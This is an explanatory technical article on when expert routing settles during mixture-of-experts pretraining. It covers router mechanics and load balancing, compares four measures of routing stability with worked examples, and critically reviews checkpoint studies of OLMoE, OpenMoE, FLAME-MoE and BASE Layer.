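# Early fixation of expert routing during mixture-of-experts pretraining

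## What does the router in a mixture-of-experts model do?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. A small trained function, the router, selects which experts to use. Many large language models have this design. Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025), in *FLAME-MoE*, name Gemini-1.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 as examples, and *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for frontier models. Researchers who looked back over the training of several such models found that the router's selections settle early and change much less afterwards. This early fixation matters because an expert can specialise only in the input it receives, so a division of labour formed early in training may last to the end.

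### Tokens, pretraining and the layer that experts replace

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. A tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces using a fixed vocabulary, in which each entry has a number called its token ID. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, trained a series of open mixture-of-experts models with a vocabulary of 256,000 entries. They also tried the LLaMA tokenizer, which has 32,000. One entry can appear millions of times in the training data, each time with different neighbours. In "she struck a match" and "they lost the match", the two uses of "match" share a token ID but are separate token occurrences. A router could send both to the same experts or to different ones, and much of the debate about early fixation is about which of these happens.

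Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model predicts tokens in a very large body of text, usually the next token given the ones before it. After each batch of text, back-propagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction error, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. One such update is a training step. Outsiders can study how routing developed by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a fully open model on 5.1 trillion tokens and released a checkpoint for every 5,000 steps, or roughly every 20 billion tokens. Xue and colleagues released five for their 8-billion-parameter model, 200 billion tokens apart, and Kang and colleagues stored ten per model. Researchers have to guess what a router did before the first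 checkpoint or between two of them.

The model represents each token occurrence as a vector of numbers called its hidden state. This vector starts as an embedding that the model looks up by token ID, so two occurrences of "match" start with identical vectors. The vector then passes through a stack of transformer blocks, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector they received.

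A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward layer. In OLMoE, each layer has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and eight of them process any given token. Each expert has an inner width of 1,024, against 8,192 for the single feed-forward layer of a comparable dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), so eight experts use about as much computation as the layer they replace. The whole model has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion per token. In a controlled comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the mixture-of-experts version reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens. It still needed about half the training time, because the larger model takes up more memory and processes fewer tokens per second.

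### From scores to a selection

Write $h$ for the hidden state that enters the layer. The standard router is a single learned matrix with one row $w_i$ for each expert $i$, and the score of expert $i$ is the product $s_i = w_i \cdot h$. The softmax function turns the scores of all $N$ experts into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$g_i(h) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The number $g_i(h)$ is the gate value of expert $i$. Top-k selection keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate value:

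$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$. The notation follows *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026). The formula comes, with small differences, from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the sparse layer.

Suppose a layer has four experts, $k = 2$, and the router gives a token the scores 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The softmax yields gate values of about 0.22, 0.61, 0.03 and 0.14. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, so the layer runs only those two and returns $0.22\,E_1(h) + 0.61\,E_2(h)$.

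The two weights in the example sum to 0.83. Some models rescale them to sum to 1, which would give 0.73 and 0.27. Others replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes these variants. Models also differ in $k$: *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) uses one expert per token, Xue and colleagues use two, and Muennighoff and colleagues use eight. The toy layer allows six possible pairs of experts, while choosing eight of OLMoE's 64 experts allows more than four billion combinations. "The same experts as before" is therefore a much more demanding condition in OLMoE than in a layer with few experts. Some models also keep certain experts switched on for every token. In FLAME-MoE, two of the eight active experts are shared in this way, so the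 router selects only six.

### What the router has to go on

The router computes its scores from a hidden state, which *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes as the attention output of the current block added to the vector from the previous layer. Even in the first block, then, the router receives information about both the token's identity and the surrounding text.

Because the scores are linear in $h$, it is possible to see how the two could compete. Leave aside the normalisation that most models apply first, and write the hidden state in the first block as $h = e + c$, where $e$ is the embedding and $c$ is what attention has added. The score of expert $i$ splits in the same way:

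$$s_i = w_i \cdot e + w_i \cdot c$$

Suppose the four scores in the earlier example are the part that comes from the embedding. If the context adds 0.6 to expert 4's score, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.1 and passes expert 1's, so the layer returns roughly $0.55\,E_2(h) + 0.22\,E_4(h)$. If the context adds only 0.4, expert 4's score reaches 0.9 and the layer still selects experts 2 and 1, with gate values that shift slightly to 0.57 and 0.21. The selection can therefore follow the token ID even when the hidden state contains a lot of contextual information, if the context rarely moves the scores enough to change which two are highest.

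Deeper blocks have no such clean split, because earlier layers have already transformed the sum many times. *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026) describes contextual information in the hidden state as entangled with other content. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) predicts that token identity dominates in early layers and that context gains influence with depth. Results from trained models are mixed. Xue and colleagues report that routing in OpenMoE depends mostly on token IDs and little on context, whereas *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* shows that colons take different routes through the layers depending on their syntactic role.

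### How the router learns

The router and the experts start from random parameters and learn together from the same prediction error, without labels for which expert should process each token. The gradient for a selected expert's gate value indicates whether giving that expert's output slightly more weight would have lowered the error, and training adjusts the router's matrix accordingly.

The selection itself gives no such signal. A tiny change in the scores either leaves the top $k$ unchanged or swaps one expert for another, and back-propagation cannot differentiate through that jump. Conventional training therefore treats the selected set as a constant and sends gradients only through the gate values, as *GRIN* (2024) and *ProbMoE* (2026) explain before proposing alternatives. In the example with experts 2 and 1, the layer never computes $E_4(h)$, so that step cannot show whether expert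 4 would have done better. Expert 4's score may still change because all the gate values share a denominator, but the change does not depend on expert 4's output.

Whether the softmax comes before or after the selection also affects how the router learns. Shazeer and colleagues select the top $k$ experts first and apply the softmax only to those experts' scores. With $k = 1$, the single gate value would always equal 1 and the router would learn nothing from it, so they chose $k > 1$. Fedus and colleagues apply the softmax to all the experts' scores before selecting one. The selected expert's gate value still varies with the scores, so their router can learn with one expert per token.

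Because the router and experts learn together, an expert that happens to receive more tokens at the start also receives more updates, improves faster, and so attracts still more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues observed that, without a countermeasure, the router tended to converge on sending all tokens to the same few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues reproduced the problem in a modern model by removing the usual countermeasure. The first layer initially sent all tokens to one expert and later sent some to a second, while the others remained almost unused. Training and validation loss were worse after only a few billion tokens.

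### Keeping the experts in use

The usual countermeasure is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training adds to the prediction error. In the version of Fedus and colleagues, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average gate value of expert $i$ over the batch before selection, and the penalty is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

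With four experts and perfectly even use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4 and the expression after $\alpha$ equals 1. It rises to 2.08 if one expert takes 70 per cent of both and the others take 10 per cent each, and to 4 if one expert takes everything. Only the averages $P_i$ have a gradient, because the fractions $f_i$ are counts. Each update therefore pushes down an expert's gate values in proportion to the share of tokens that expert currently receives. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which Muennighoff and colleagues and Kang and colleagues also use.

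The penalty depends only on the size of each expert's share. A router that sorts tokens by ID and one that sorts them by topic can incur the same penalty if both divide the tokens evenly. But a router that sends a whole topic to one expert is penalised if that topic makes up half the data. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this restriction limits specialisation and would like future models to do without it.

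A second penalty, the router z-loss, keeps the scores small. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) introduced it because large sparse models often diverged during training. For each token, the penalty is the square of the logarithm of $\sum_j e^{s_j}$, which is about 6.2 in the four-expert example. Adding 10 to every score would leave the gate values unchanged but raise the penalty to about 156. Large scores are a problem because training commonly uses a compact number format that rounds large numbers coarsely. Zoph and colleagues give the example of ten scores at 128 and one at 128.5, where rounding erases the difference and lowers the leading expert's gate value from 0.142 to 0.091. In their tests, four of six ordinary runs were stable, as were all three runs with the z-loss. This is weak evidence by itself, since three runs in a row would be stable about 30 per cent of the time at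 the ordinary rate, but Muennighoff and colleagues later also found fewer loss spikes and better results with the z-loss.

Some models also set a hard limit, called expert capacity, on how many tokens each expert may process in a batch. It equals the number of tokens divided by the number of experts, times a capacity factor that leaves some slack. Fedus and colleagues needed this limit because their hardware requires array sizes that are fixed in advance. With 800 tokens, four experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 250 tokens. If the router sends 300 tokens to one expert, the layer drops 50 of them, so they skip the experts and pass to the next layer unchanged. Fedus and colleagues typically saw less than 1 per cent of tokens dropped. OLMoE has no such limit, but OpenMoE does, so the expert that its router selects for a token does not always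 process it.

The router can therefore learn very different ways of dividing tokens among experts. Studies of early fixation examine when in pretraining the experts selected for a given token occurrence stop changing, and whether the selection after that depends on the token ID alone or also on the surrounding text.

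## How can one tell whether routing has settled?

Researchers run several checkpoints on the same held-out text and record which experts the router selects for each token occurrence. If the text varied, a change of expert could come from a change in the input. Jha and colleagues, for example, used one fixed batch of 16,384 tokens and switched off dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network during training. Researchers commonly summarise the resulting table of expert numbers in four ways, which can give very different answers for the same model.

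The table below shows invented data for four experts, with each token routed to one expert. The five checkpoints are equally spaced, and the last is at the end of training.

| Token occurrence | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "match" (a) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "match" (b) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "match" (c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "match" (d) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
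| "the" (a) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "the" (b) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "the" (c) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| "the" (d) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Two occurrences of "match" alternate between experts 1 and 2, which could happen if the two experts had almost equal scores. The occurrences of "the" move one at a time from expert 3 to expert 4 and stay there.

### Overlap of a token ID's expert distribution

The coarsest measure pools all occurrences of a token ID. Let $p_x^{(t)}(i)$ be the share of the occurrences of token ID $x$ that go to expert $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and let $T$ be the final checkpoint. With one expert per token, the overlap is

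$$O_x(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(p_x^{(t)}(i),\; p_x^{(T)}(i)\right)$$

This measure equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no experts. Comparing two bar charts of a token's experts by eye estimates the same quantity.

In the table, the overlap for "match" is 100 per cent because at every checkpoint two occurrences go to expert 1 and two go to expert 2. But half of the occurrences change expert from one checkpoint to the next. Pooling the occurrences hides these changes, so this measure cannot show whether routing has settled for a token in a particular context.

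High overlap is also weak evidence that routing has settled if the distribution is flat. Two unrelated routers that each spread a frequent token evenly over 64 experts would have nearly 100 per cent overlap. Overlap is informative when most of a token's occurrences go to a few experts, because unrelated routers would rarely send them to the same few.

The choice of tokens also matters. Kang and colleagues selected the two token IDs most closely tied to each expert at the end of training, traced their shares back through earlier checkpoints, and found that the shares rose over time. Some rise is expected because this procedure selects tokens whose final share happens to be high.

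### Router saturation and the level expected by chance

Router saturation follows individual occurrences. Let $\mathcal{E}_j^{(t)}$ be the set of $k$ experts with the highest scores for occurrence $j$ at checkpoint $t$, and let $M$ be the number of occurrences. Muennighoff and colleagues define saturation as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\left|\mathcal{E}_j^{(t)} \cap \mathcal{E}_j^{(T)}\right|}{k}$$

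Saturation is the proportion of an occurrence's experts at a given checkpoint that also appear in its final set. In the invented table, saturation for "match" is 50 per cent at checkpoint 2, rises to 100 per cent at checkpoint 3 and falls back to 50 per cent at checkpoint 4. For "the", it rises steadily from 0 to 75 per cent over the first four checkpoints.

Even a router that selected experts at random would sometimes agree with the final one. With 64 experts and $k = 1$, it would do so in 1 case out of 64, or 1.6 per cent. With $k = 8$, each of the final eight experts has a probability of 8/64 of being in a random selection, so on average one of the eight matches and the chance level is 12.5 per cent. A simple correction subtracts the chance level and rescales the result so that full agreement still equals 1:

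$$\frac{S - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

Muennighoff and colleagues report that OLMoE's top-8 saturation was up to about 60 per cent at the first checkpoint they examined. Correcting for chance overlap gives $(0.60 - 0.125)/(1 - 0.125) \approx 0.54$. If 54 per cent of occurrences already had their complete final set of experts and the rest had random sets, the raw figure would be about 60 per cent. With $k = 1$, the correction would reduce the same raw figure only to 59 per cent, so raw values for different $k$ are not directly comparable.

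These chance levels assume that all experts are equally busy. If one of four experts takes 70 per cent of tokens and the others take 10 per cent each, two independent random selections in those proportions agree 52 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent under even use. Counting shared experts would also inflate agreement. If a study included FLAME-MoE's two shared experts among the eight active ones, agreement could never fall below 25 per cent.

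An average overlap of 60 per cent could mean that six in ten token occurrences are routed to all eight of their final experts and the rest to none of them, or that every occurrence is routed to about five of its final eight. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude from this figure that the model already uses the same eight experts as at the end of pretraining, but an average overlap cannot establish that.

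Saturation also ignores the gate values. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the router can keep adjusting each expert's weight even at 100 per cent saturation. Conversely, if the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have almost equal scores, a tiny change can swap them and lower the overlap for that token by an eighth, even though both may contribute little to the output.

### Routing stability between neighbouring checkpoints

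Routing stability compares each checkpoint with the one before it. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the expert with the highest score for occurrence $j$ at checkpoint $t$, then

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{M}\,\left|\left\{\,j : a_j^{(t)} = a_j^{(t-1)}\right\}\right|$$

Jha and colleagues calculated this share for each mixture-of-experts layer and averaged it over the layers. With 64 experts, the chance level is again about 1.6 per cent. They compared only the top expert, even though their models use several per token. If the two highest-scoring experts swap places, the occurrence counts as changed, although the layer still runs the same experts.

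A high value can hide a lot of movement. Suppose 95 per cent of occurrences keep their top expert over one interval, the changes in each interval are independent of earlier ones, and no occurrence ever returns to an expert it has left. After ten intervals the share with the original expert is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Agreement of 95 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints is compatible with only 60 per cent agreement over ten intervals, but also with other outcomes. If a different 5 per cent of occurrences changed expert at each interval, agreement over ten intervals would fall to 50 per cent. If the same 5 per cent switched back and forth between two experts, all occurrences would be back with their original expert after ten intervals. Routing stability alone cannot distinguish these cases.

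Measured stability therefore depends on the spacing between checkpoints. Under the same assumptions, a router with 95 per cent stability over 200 steps would have about 77 per cent over 1,000 steps. Jha and colleagues saved checkpoints 200 steps apart in most runs and 1,000 steps apart in some, and compared stability only between runs with equal spacing. In their main runs, stability rose from about 60 per cent at the second checkpoint to over 95 per cent at the end.

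### The last fluctuation step

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *StableMoE*, define the last fluctuation step of a token occurrence as the last training step at which its expert differs from its final expert:

$$\ell_j = \max\left\{\,t : a_j^{(t)} \neq a_j^{(T)}\right\}$$

In practice, $t$ runs over the checkpoints a study examines. In the invented table, "the" (a) has its last fluctuation at checkpoint 1 and "the" (d) at checkpoint 4. The two alternating occurrences of "match" also have theirs at checkpoint 4, although both were routed to their final expert at checkpoints 1 and 3. The last fluctuation is the strictest of the four measures, because a single late departure from the final expert determines it, however many earlier checkpoints agree.

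| Measure | "match", checkpoint 2 | "match", checkpoint 3 | "the", checkpoint 2 | "the", checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution overlap with final | 100% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Router saturation | 50% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Routing stability since previous checkpoint | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Occurrences with no fluctuation from this checkpoint on | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Routing for "the" looks more settled than routing for "match" by routing stability, but less settled by distribution overlap and by saturation at both checkpoints. The results differ because routing for "the" changes slowly but permanently, whereas routing for "match" changes often but always changes back.

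Three of the measures always fall in the same order when each token is routed to one expert. An occurrence that never fluctuates again must already have its final expert, so the share of such occurrences cannot exceed saturation. An occurrence that already has its final expert counts toward the same expert in both distributions, so saturation cannot exceed the distribution overlap. Overlap will therefore tend to show earlier fixation than the last fluctuation step, even on identical data. Routing stability does not fit into this order because it does not use the final checkpoint.

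### Settled routing or slower training?

Late in training, routing may also stop changing because the whole model is barely changing. The learning rate scales the size of each update, and most training schedules lower it over time. Muennighoff and colleagues reduced it to zero over the last 100 billion tokens. At a learning rate of zero, any router would be perfectly stable, so high stability near the end of training is weak evidence that the router in particular has settled.

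Changes in routing are more informative when the learning rate is constant or rising. In the work by Kang and colleagues, most layers had passed 70 per cent saturation by the midpoint of training, so less than 30 per cent of the selections in those layers differed from the final ones, even though the learning rate stayed at its maximum until the last tenth of training. Jha and colleagues list a warm-up of 2,000 steps, during which the learning rate rises. Stability in their small models increased sharply between steps 200 and 600, so a falling learning rate cannot explain that increase.

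A small learning rate does not guarantee stable routing either. In *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens switched experts during the last epoch, or pass through the training data. They expected few switches because the parameters were almost constant by then, but up to 33 per cent of tokens switched. One possible reason is that some tokens were nearly tied between experts, since even very small updates can reverse a near-tie. The figure also depends on how many training steps separate the two measurements. If 5 per cent of tokens switched every 200 steps and none switched back, a third would have switched after about 1,600 steps. A long epoch could therefore produce this result even in a router with 95 per cent stability by the measure of Jha and colleagues.

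A better test compares the router with the rest of the network over the same interval. If expert selections stay the same while the layers that feed the router are still changing, the stability is more specific to routing.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison of the neurons inside experts (the units in each expert's hidden layer) in three open model families. They scored a neuron's importance for a subject area by multiplying its activation by the expert's gate value, combining the results over all tokens in a text sample, and scaling the total by the size of the neuron's output weights. They then ranked the neurons at each checkpoint and calculated how closely the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints agreed, with 1 meaning the same order.

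During pretraining, the median correlations for neurons were between 0.842 and 0.939. Rankings of whole experts were more stable, so the experts' relative importance was changing less than their contents. During post-training, which adapts a model to instructions and preferences, the neuron correlations were 0.997 to 0.998. Stable routing in that phase would be poor evidence about the router, since very little else was changing.

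This comparison is only indirect evidence that routing settles before the rest of the model. An expert can keep its rank even if many of its tokens are replaced by others, just as "match" keeps its distribution across experts while its individual occurrences switch between them. Adding up the importance of many neurons also averages out random variation, which alone would make expert rankings look steadier than neuron rankings. A direct test would track both which experts process each token occurrence and how that occurrence's hidden state changes.

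### Does the BASE Layer measurement contradict early fixation?

The best-known evidence against early fixation comes from Dai and colleagues, who wanted to show that routing fluctuates too much and proposed freezing it as a remedy. They measured when each token's routing last fluctuated in BASE Layer, an earlier mixture-of-experts design. The last fluctuation came after 20 per cent of training for 40.9 per cent of tokens, after the halfway point for 29.1 per cent, and after 80 per cent of training for 15.4 per cent.

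The model was small by current standards, with 12 transformer blocks and a single expert layer in the middle that sent each token to one of 32 experts. Training took 60,000 steps, and Dai and colleagues recorded the experts of the validation tokens every 500 steps, which gives 120 checks. Of these, 96 fall in the last 80 per cent of training. A token would still count towards the 40.9 per cent if it had its final expert at 95 of those 96 checks and a different one at the second-to-last.

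Because the measure is so strict, subtracting it from 100 per cent gives a lower bound on top-1 saturation. At least 59.1 per cent of tokens were already routed to their final expert after a fifth of training, at least 70.9 per cent after half and at least 84.6 per cent after four fifths. With 32 experts, the chance level is 3.1 per cent. A study that reported only these bounds could have presented the same run as settling early.

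How much higher the true saturation was depends on whether tokens left their experts permanently or only briefly. Suppose that, after the 20 per cent mark, every token had a 0.55 per cent chance of leaving its expert at each check. Over 96 checks, 40.9 per cent of tokens would leave at least once. The same probability predicts 28 per cent for the second half of training and 12 per cent for the last fifth, fairly close to the measured 29.1 and 15.4 per cent. Saturation at the 20 per cent mark would have been about 59 per cent if every departure were permanent, and above 99 per cent if every token came back by the next check. The three percentages are compatible with either case, so the strict measure could account for almost all of the apparent disagreement or none of it.

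The timing gives a slight reason to suspect brief departures. Dai and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly after a short warm-up, which should make permanent moves rarer towards the end. However, their figures work out to about 0.5 per cent per check between 20 and 80 per cent of training and about 0.7 per cent per check in the last fifth. Tokens that keep alternating between two nearly tied experts would produce this rise, because their last fluctuation nearly always falls close to the end. BASE Layer may add to the alternation, since it balances the load by assigning a whole batch of tokens jointly. If the validation checks used the same procedure, a token could change expert because the scores of other tokens had changed.

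The percentages also refer to a short run. At about 512,000 tokens per step, 60,000 steps come to roughly 31 billion tokens, and the 20 per cent mark falls at about 6 billion. OLMoE's first released checkpoint comes after about 20 billion tokens. Much of the fluctuation in BASE Layer therefore happened at token counts too low for studies of larger models to observe, and 20 per cent of one model's training may be fewer tokens than 1 per cent of another's. Calculating saturation from the expert assignments that Dai and colleagues recorded would show how many of the late fluctuations were only brief departures.

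## How early does routing settle in models whose checkpoints were studied?

Four research groups have compared the router's selections across checkpoints of models they trained themselves, and all four concluded that routing settles early. But their first checkpoints range from about 0.2 billion to 200 billion tokens into training, and they used three different measures. In two of these models, how evenly the load was spread across experts kept changing long after the selections had supposedly settled.

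### Two tokens in OpenMoE

Xue and colleagues based their 2024 claim of early fixation on the 8-billion-parameter version of OpenMoE, in which the router selects two of 32 experts. For two token IDs, "ed" and "an", they plotted the share of the token's occurrences that went to each expert at different checkpoints. The plots for different checkpoints overlapped almost completely. Both tokens occur in many different contexts ("ed" ends both "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be a whole word or the start of "another"), but most of their occurrences went to the same few experts. Two unrelated routers would be unlikely to produce such similar plots, so the overlap is good evidence that the routing preferences for these two tokens were in place by the earliest checkpoint compared.

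The preferences also survived a large change in training. For the first 780 billion tokens, Xue and colleagues used the UL2 mixture of tasks, in which the model continued a text from its opening in half of the examples and filled in masked stretches in the other half. After that, it only predicted the next token. The share of code in the training data fell at the same time, from 52.25 per cent to 15 per cent according to the table of data sources, although the discussion of routing gives 20 per cent. Token prediction accuracy dropped noticeably at the switch, because the new task was harder and code is easy to predict, but the experts for "ed" and "an" stayed the same. This is a stronger test at later checkpoints, since one at 800 billion tokens comes only 20 billion after the switch, while one at a trillion comes 220 billion after it.

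The plots are weaker evidence of when the preferences formed. Xue and colleagues suggest that the router probably learned them "at the warmup stage or so". Their discussion does not specify which checkpoints were plotted, but the released ones begin at 200 billion tokens. At about two million tokens per step, that is 100,000 steps, or 18 per cent of the run. Warm-ups are usually far shorter. Kang and colleagues used about 110 steps for their largest model, and Jha and colleagues list 2,000. A router that settled after 2,000 steps could produce the same plots as one that settled after 90,000. The suggested timing is therefore a guess, though later measurements on other models make it more plausible.

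The common word fragments "ed" and "an" are also a small sample from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A token that makes up one thousandth of the training text would have appeared 200 million times before the first released checkpoint, but one that makes up a ten-millionth would have appeared only 20,000 times. Routing for rare tokens could therefore settle much later than for these two, and the plots would not show it. The plots also pool all occurrences of a token, which hides changes in how individual occurrences are routed.

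### Individual token occurrences in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues tracked individual token occurrences and started ten times earlier, at about 20 billion tokens. At that point, in the layers with the highest agreement, about 60 per cent of the top eight experts were already the same as in the final model. By 40 per cent of training, or about two trillion tokens, the highest agreement was about 80 per cent, an average of between six and seven of the eight experts.

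The OLMoE paper describes the first checkpoint as 1 per cent of pretraining, but 20 billion tokens are only about 0.4 per cent of the 5.1 trillion used in pretraining. The step count gives the same result, with the checkpoint at step 5,000 of roughly 1.22 million. OLMoE's routing therefore settled even earlier in the run than the stated percentage implies.

If OLMoE's agreement started at the chance level of 12.5 per cent, it rose by about 47 percentage points over the first 20 billion tokens and by another 20 points over the next two trillion, so the initial change per token was more than 200 times as fast. This estimate is rough because the highest figures at the two checkpoints may come from different layers, but no plausible correction would remove a difference that large.

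This is the best evidence of early fixation in a model trained on trillions of tokens, but the fixation was far from complete. After two trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as OpenMoE received in its whole training run, about one in five of OLMoE's selected experts still differed from the final ones, even in the most settled layers. Some of these differences may come from near-ties between experts, which flip back and forth until the end of training. Comparing two late checkpoints would help estimate how many, since near-ties would also flip between them.

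### Shorter runs with earlier checkpoints

Most of the fast initial change in routing was over by OLMoE's first checkpoint. Kang and colleagues trained seven models on much less text, and their checkpoints show an earlier stage of training. The largest model has 10.3 billion parameters, uses 1.7 billion of them per token, and trained on 23.1 billion tokens in 11,029 steps. Its ten checkpoints are evenly spaced, so the first comes after about 1,100 steps, or 2.3 billion tokens. Saturation rose sharply in the first few thousand steps, and most layers had passed 70 per cent by the midpoint of training, at about 11.5 billion tokens.

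Kang and colleagues conclude from these curves that the router converges early in pretraining. This is true measured in tokens, but the case is weaker as a share of the run, because 3,000 steps are already 27 per cent of this model's training. A router that drifted at a steady rate from chance agreement to its final selections would, at the midpoint, have a saturation of about 51 per cent for the top expert and 56 per cent for the top eight. A saturation of 70 per cent is clearly higher, but it leaves room for considerable change in the second half.

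Other measurements from the same model show change after the first checkpoint. Kang and colleagues calculated the share of one expert's tokens that also go to another expert. In the last layer, the highest value for any pair rose from 0.51 at the first checkpoint to 0.70 at the end. They also tracked the tokens most closely tied to each expert in that layer. For some experts the connection was clear early, while for others it grew gradually or fluctuated. The last layer is among those where saturation rises fastest, so these changes occurred in a layer that appeared to be among the first to settle.

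Jha and colleagues studied an even earlier period. Their smallest models use 80 million parameters per token, and the main version has 64 experts per layer, four of which process each token. They measured routing stability between checkpoints 200 steps apart.

| Interval | Tokens with the same top expert |
|---|---|
| Start of training to step 200 | about 2% (chance level) |
| Step 200 to step 400 | about 60% |
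| Step 400 to step 600 | over 75% |
| Intervals in the second half of training | over 90% |
| End of training | over 95% |

Jha and colleagues trained some of their models repeatedly on the same text, but the curves for different amounts of repetition did not separate until step 600, so the early rise also occurred in models that saw each text only once. The researchers call this process router ossification.

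In these models, the lasting assignments began to form after the first update, and many were in place within a few hundred steps. In the first interval, tokens kept their first expert at a rate close to chance. If training had merely reinforced the randomly initialised router's assignments, many more tokens would have kept their first expert.

The share of training those steps represent is less clear. Jha and colleagues put step 400 at 10 per cent of training, which implies a run of 4,000 steps. But they list a batch of 512 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. At that size, the 1.6 billion training tokens would last only about 1,526 steps, and step 400 would come at 26 per cent. The listed warm-up of 2,000 steps would then be longer than the run. Presumably at least one of these settings does not apply to the smallest models.

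The length of the run also affects what 90 per cent stability means. The second half of a 4,000-step run contains ten intervals of 200 steps, compared with about four in a 1,526-step run. If a random 10 per cent of tokens permanently left their top expert in each interval, only 35 per cent would still have their halfway expert after ten intervals, compared with 66 per cent after four. True persistence was probably higher, because stability kept rising and some tokens will have returned to their halfway expert. Comparing the halfway checkpoint directly with the last one would measure it.

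### Differences between layers, expert ranks and model sizes

Deeper layers settle earlier in both OLMoE and FLAME-MoE. Muennighoff and colleagues found that layer 0, the first layer of OLMoE, settled much later than all the others. FLAME-MoE has an ordinary feed-forward network in its first layer, so its first router is in layer 2. Kang and colleagues found that its shallower expert layers generally took longer to settle, which suggests that the lag in OLMoE is not just a peculiarity of the first layer.

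The router in layer 0 is the slowest to settle, which is surprising if settling only means learning which token ID goes to which expert. This router receives a vector that is still close to the token's embedding, so sorting tokens by ID should be easiest there. Any explanation of early fixation has to account for this result.

Differences between layers also affect how to read the other results. Jha and colleagues averaged stability over all layers, so an average of 60 per cent could come from 80 per cent in the last layers and 40 per cent in the first. Xue and colleagues plotted only the third expert layer in OpenMoE because they saw no significant differences in routing between layers. But that model has few expert layers, each separated from the next by five ordinary blocks, and a visual comparison of pooled distributions would miss many differences that saturation can reveal.

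OLMoE and FLAME-MoE give opposite results on whether the top expert is more stable than a larger set. In OLMoE, the top expert took longer to settle than the set of eight. In FLAME-MoE, Kang and colleagues found higher agreement when they compared fewer experts, so the top expert was the most stable. Chance overlap could explain a small gap in OLMoE. After correction for chance, 60 per cent agreement on eight experts is equivalent to 55 per cent agreement on one, so a gap of five percentage points would not show that the top expert settled later. In FLAME-MoE, chance would have raised agreement more for larger sets, which makes the greater stability of the top expert more convincing.

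Either pattern can arise from ordinary changes in the scores. If one expert leads by a wide margin while the eighth and ninth are almost level, small updates will change the set but not the top expert. If eight experts are well ahead of the rest but close to one another, their order will change more easily than the set's membership. FLAME-MoE may be prone to the first pattern when the comparison covers eight experts, because its router selects only six. The seventh and eighth experts do not process the token, so the router gets no direct signal from their outputs about how to rank them. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because agreement was also higher for one expert than for two or four, and those comparisons all fall within the selected six.

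The two models also cover different stages of training, since FLAME-MoE's run ends at about the token count of OLMoE's first checkpoint. A router might first settle on each token's top expert, then on the full set of experts, and later reorder that set as the gate values continue to adjust. The two sets of results can't be combined to test this, because the models differ in their data, expert selection and learning rates. Testing it would require a single long run with both early and late checkpoints.

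Larger models seem to settle more slowly, at least in their shallow layers. Kang and colleagues found that saturation for the top expert in layer 2 started notably lower in the largest FLAME-MoE model than in smaller ones, and that more of its shallow layers were slow to saturate. They suggest that larger models keep more room to refine their routing. However, the larger models also trained on more text. After its first checkpoint, the model with 290 million active parameters had about 10 billion of its 11.4 billion training tokens left, while the largest model had about 21 billion left. Saturation compares each checkpoint with the end of the run, so a router with twice as much training left has more opportunity to move away from its early selections. Separating the effect of size from that of training length would require comparing models trained on the same number of tokens.

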